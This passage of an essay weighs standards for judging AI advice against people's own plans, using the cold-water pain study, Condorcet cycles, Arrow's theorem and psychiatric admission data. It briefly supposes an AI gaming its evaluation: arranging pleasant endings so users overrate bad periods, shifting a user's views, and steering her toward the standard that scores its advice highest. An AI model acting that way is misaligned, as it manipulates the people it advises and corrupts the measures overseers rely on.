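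A cold-water experiment shows the conflict more clearly because each person tried both versions. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less*, Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues (1993) had 32 students hold one hand in 14°C water for 60 seconds. The students did the same with the other hand, then kept it in for another 30 seconds while the water warmed by about one degree, which most found less painful but still unpleasant. When asked which version to repeat, 22 chose the longer one.

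Kahneman and colleagues call this choice a mistake. The longer version contained all the pain of the shorter one and more, and no student suggested that a better memory was worth the extra pain. Their judgment seems right about half a minute in cold water, but it treats the pain felt at each moment as what matters and the memory as an error, which is harder to accept when someone will live with the memory for years. Memory can also affect health. About 53% of patients who had the longer colonoscopy came back for another within roughly five years, against 48% of the rest, although the difference was significant only after adjustment for their medical history. If a milder memory brings people back for a test that can catch cancer early, the longer procedure might be better for survival as well as for memory.

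An AI trained to get people to rate their experiences highly afterward could learn to arrange good endings. Suppose Maya has eleven miserable months on the ward, and the AI helps her plan a pleasant December. If the same pattern holds over a year, which neither experiment tested, then when a researcher calls in January, she will rate the year more highly than her moods during it would justify.

### A vote with no winner

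When standards conflict, the obvious remedy is to let them vote. Research on AI advice has not yet applied them all to the same decisions, although people who give advice for a living preferred AI replies to forum comments and the British trial found no lasting gain in well-being. Suppose a study did apply three standards, and compared the AI's advice with the person's own plan and the advice of a close friend:

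| Standard | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with experts | AI | Person | Friend |
| Later endorsement | Person | Friend | AI |
| Measured outcomes | Friend | AI | Person |

The AI beats the person on two of the three standards, expert judgment and outcomes. The person beats the friend on expert judgment and later endorsement, and the friend beats the AI on later endorsement and outcomes. So whichever adviser someone picks as the best, another does better on two of the three standards.

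Condorcet, who proved the jury theorem, also discovered this problem in voting. A researcher could decide the result by choosing the order of the comparisons, because whoever is left out of the first comparison wins the second. If the AI is compared with the person first, the AI wins and then loses to the friend. If the person is compared with the friend first, the person wins and then loses to the AI. A study that left out the friend could truthfully report that the AI beat the person on most standards, but readers would not learn that a phone call to a friend beat the AI by the same margin.

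More elaborate voting rules do not remove the difficulty. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no rule for combining rankings can meet four modest-looking conditions at once. The rule should work for any set of rankings, follow them when they are unanimous, compare any two options using only the rankings of those two, and not let one voter always determine the result. The proof applies equally when the rankings come from standards instead of voters.

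Averaging scores avoids the cycle by using how far apart the advisers are, but it requires a common scale. Suppose that on each standard the best adviser scores 80, the middle one 70 and the worst 60. All three then average 70. If the researcher stretches the outcome scale to 90, 70 and 50, the friend wins with an average of about 73, even though the advice is the same. Stretching the expert scale instead makes the AI win.

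Emanuel and colleagues used money as the common scale to estimate the annual cost of admitting judgment-call patients, valuing the additional deaths at $66.7 million and the additional violent crimes at about $1.4 million. The calculation is useful for a county deciding how to spend its budget, but it puts no dollar value on losing one's freedom or on later being glad of the admission. Anyone who added those values would have to decide how many grateful patients outweigh one death.

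Another problem with voting, even when there are only two advisers, is that someone has to decide what counts as one standard. If a researcher adds a second well-being questionnaire, measured outcomes get two votes, and an AI that was losing two votes to one can tie.

### Agreement, ranking and separate scores

A cautious researcher could say that the AI knows better only when every standard favours it. The best argument for this rule is that people can accept the conclusion whichever theory of well-being they hold. It also suits decisions where a wrongful intervention is worse than a missed one. Aftab recommends a similar rule for psychiatry, where doctors should admit a patient involuntarily only if the doctors are certain it is necessary and think other clinicians would agree. North Carolina already requires two physicians to agree.

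However, a rule that requires the standards to agree often gives no answer. If each of three independent standards favours the AI in 60% of disputes, all three favour it in 0.6³, or about 22%, and all three favour the person in about 6%. The remaining 72% have to be settled some other way. Aftab's rule releases the patient when doctors disagree, whereas a rule that required agreement before release would keep the same patient in hospital. The right default can also vary from place to place. Emanuel and colleagues note that Allegheny County admits an unusually high share of people, and that where doctors admit fewer, patients whose admission is a judgment call might benefit from it.

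Ranking the standards gives an answer in more cases. A researcher might put survival first, later endorsement second and expert opinion third, and move down the list only when the standard above shows no difference. The case for putting survival first is strong in psychiatry. The law allows involuntary admission to prevent harm, so if admission causes deaths, it seems perverse to defend it because the survivors are grateful.

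For Maya's career, however, people with different theories of well-being would choose different rankings. A strict ranking also lets a trivial difference on the top standard override a huge difference on every other one. Requiring a minimum difference seems sensible, but it can bring the cycle back. Suppose mood decides only when the gap is at least half a point, and later endorsement decides otherwise:

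| Adviser | Average mood (0 to 10) | Later endorsement |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 7.0 | 80% |
| Person | 7.3 | 70% |
| Friend | 7.6 | 60% |

The AI beats the person on endorsement, and the person beats the friend on endorsement, because the mood gap in each comparison is too small to count. But the friend beats the AI on mood, because the gap between them is 0.6, which is large enough to count.

Researchers can avoid all this by reporting each score separately. Readers can then apply whichever rule they prefer, which they couldn't do if they had only a combined score. Separate scores can also reveal a conflict that an average would hide. Emanuel and colleagues found hints that, among patients doctors were least inclined to admit, admission increased deaths most but reduced violent-crime charges. The pattern was not statistically significant, but if it were real, it would matter to readers who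 care about the patient and to those who care about public safety.

Reporting a separate score for each standard lets a company advertise the score it likes best. Suppose an AI and the people it advises are equally good, and each has an even chance of scoring higher on each of three independent standards. The AI will then score higher on at least one of them 87.5% of the time. Separate scores also don't settle what to do when the standards disagree, and an emergency room doctor has to act. They still seem the best default for research, if researchers name the standards in advance and publish all the results.

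### Letting the person choose the standard

The remaining option is to ask the person, before anyone gives advice, how to judge the result. Maya might say that she cares most about how she feels from day to day. Someone with a recurring mental illness could write, while well, that doctors should judge a future admission by whether it helps her keep her job and her flat, rather than by whether she thanks them for it. This approach is attractive because philosophers have not settled which theory of well-being is true, and it is her life. She should choose the standard in advance, as researchers should, because otherwise she could wait for the results and pick one that favours her own plan.

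Letting Maya choose the standard makes the test circular only for some standards. If she chooses her present approval, the AI can at best tie with her, so the test can't show whether she is wrong about her own good. But if she chooses daily mood, the result can easily go against her. Suppose researchers recruit many people who chose daily mood and whose plans conflict with the AI's advice, and those who follow the AI turn out to be in better moods. Then the AI's recommendations were better on average than people's own plans, by a measure those people chose themselves.

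Maya therefore again has the final say about her ends, but not about the facts, her own reactions or the means. A test like this can reveal her mistakes about the last three, but it cannot show that she was wrong to care about her moods. Someone who believes that Maya's attitudes determine what is good for her will see little problem with this. An objective list theorist will object, because Maya might choose to be judged by how much she impresses her sister, and an AI that helped her waste four years on that would get a perfect score.

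Maya could also choose a standard that fits her own values poorly. At 34 she may choose daily mood, then discover at 40 that she cares much more about what she has achieved. Letting her revise the standard would respect that change, but it would also let the AI raise its score by changing her mind. People who choose different standards also need separate comparisons. If they split evenly into three groups, getting a firm answer for each would take about three times as many participants.

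The AI should also have no part in choosing the standard. Maya might ask a system she has used for years whether to judge her decision by her mood, her savings or how she feels about it later. If the system steers her towards the standard that scores its advice highest, it can raise its score without improving the advice, even if she believes she chose the standard herself.
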